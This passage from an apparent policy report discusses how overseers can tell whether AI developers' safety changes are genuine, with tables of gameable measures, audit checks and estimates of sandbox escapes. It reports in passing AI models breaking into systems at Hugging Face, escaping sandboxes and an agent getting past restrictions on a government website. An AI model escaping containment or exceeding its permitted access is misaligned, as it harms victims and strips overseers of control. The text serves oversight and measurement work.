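| A law in force | The change follows legal definitions and dates, and rivals make it too | It costs far more than the penalty, or covers models the law doesn't |
| Fear of a new law or a lawsuit | Lawyers or lobbyists proposed it | Engineers had proposed it earlier |
| An incident | It starts within days and repairs the control that failed | Rivals with no incident make the same change |
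| Customers | Contracts demand it, or sales had fallen | It covers research that customers never see |
| Staff | Internal memos asked for it before the incident | The staff who asked for it had already left without getting it |

The May framework was the clearest response to a law, because OpenAI said it wrote the document to match emerging legal requirements. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released and only in some cases to those it uses internally. The August monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, including models available only inside the company. The incident explains this wider coverage better than the law does, because unreleased research models did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

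Anthropic is a partial comparison. It faced the same laws in August and had also disclosed break-ins by its own models, but it did not announce a similar pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. So the laws alone probably didn't cause OpenAI's pause. The two companies may have acted differently because of the severity of OpenAI's incident, Astra's hacking ability or the views of OpenAI's leaders.

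Fear of future laws is harder to rule out. A bill introduced in Congress in July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. OpenAI's 35-second stop would help the company comply, but it also fixes what failed in September. Dated design documents could show which came first. If engineers proposed the new system right after the escape, the bill probably had little to do with it.

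An overseer may care less about what caused a change than about whether it lasts. According to The Next Web, Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but said how long it lasts would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public. If it still devotes 20% to monitoring when computing power is short and a rival is about to release a better model, that will be stronger evidence of lasting change than anything it announced in August.

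### A plan for measuring the effect

An overseer can track a small number of measures at every frontier developer, provided that it plans for how companies might game each one:

| Measure | How a developer could game it | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Working days of outside testing before release | Give testers a restricted or outdated version | Compare the tested version with the released one |
| Unfavourable findings published | Publish trivial ones | Compare them with the auditor's full list |
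| Near misses reported | Report many minor ones, or define serious ones away | Have an auditor search a sample of logs |
| Releases delayed or cancelled for safety | Announce an unrealistic date and then "delay" | Require planned dates, in confidence, before testing begins |
| Minutes from an alert to a full stop | Make the monitor less sensitive, so fewer alerts occur | Stage escapes without warning |
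| Safety staff's objections that leaders overruled | Discourage staff from writing objections down | Interview staff, including those who have left |

No single measure is reliable. A rise in reported near misses could mean that containment is getting worse or that staff have become more honest. An overseer can tell which is happening by estimating how many incidents the developer misses.

Suppose a developer finds 40 sandbox escapes in three months. An auditor independently searches the same logs and finds 30, including 20 the developer had already found. The developer caught two-thirds of the auditor's cases, so if it caught the same share of all escapes, there were about 60. If it reports 54 the next year and the estimated total by the same method is again 60, the developer is reporting more because it is detecting more, and its containment has stayed about the same. The true totals are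 probably somewhat higher, because both searches are likely to miss the best-hidden escapes.

Overseers should also measure the delay between an incident and its report. TechSpot reports that one of OpenAI's agents got past restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics in June 2026, but the authorities heard about it only in September. Reporting deadlines usually run from discovery, so an overseer should record when the event happened as well as when the developer discovered it and told the victim.

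#### Using the laws' different starting dates

When states adopt a law at different times, researchers often compare companies in states that have it with companies in states that don't. This doesn't work well for frontier AI. The same few developers sell the same models everywhere, so a New York law changes their conduct in California too.

Researchers can instead compare practices that a law covers with similar ones that it doesn't:

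| Date | What changes | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New York requires incident reports within 72 hours | Time taken to report covered incidents | Time taken to disclose near misses outside the law |
| 1 January 2027 | New York requires more detailed frameworks than California | Detail on the topics New York adds | Detail on topics both states already covered |
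| 1 January 2028 | Illinois requires yearly audits | Faults corrected in areas the auditor examined | Faults corrected elsewhere in the company |

Suppose developers take an average of 12 days to report covered incidents in 2026 and 3 days in 2027. Over the same period, the time they take to disclose other near misses falls from 30 days to 28. Something other than the law may have made developers 2 days faster, so the law's effect is closer to 7 days than to 9.

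Companies may prepare early, which would make the law seem less effective than it was. The White House accord complicates the Illinois comparison, because six companies agreed to hire auditors a year before the state requires it. The July break-ins also made developers more alert, regardless of the law. An evaluator should therefore collect figures for all of 2026 and decide in advance what result would count as no effect.

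There are few AI developers, and they react to the same news and copy one another, which limits any conclusion. If six companies were independent and each equally likely to get better or worse, all six would improve by chance only once in 64 times, but those odds don't apply to companies that influence one another. Researchers could compare hundreds of workplaces in California's inspection study. In AI, they will have to rely more on internal documents and interviews to explain why each company changed.

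#### Looking at weeks when nobody was checking

A scheduled audit mostly shows how a company behaves when it expects one. An overseer can learn more by choosing past weeks at random and asking for their logs. If a developer's monitor ran for 99% of the hours in the week before each audit but only 85% in the randomly chosen weeks, its staff took more care when they expected an audit. For this to work, the developer would have to store its logs in a form that nobody could alter afterwards.

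Once developers know that an overseer may review the logs from any week, good results could reflect fear of being caught. The best evidence of integrity would therefore be logs that developers kept before anyone announced that an overseer might read them.
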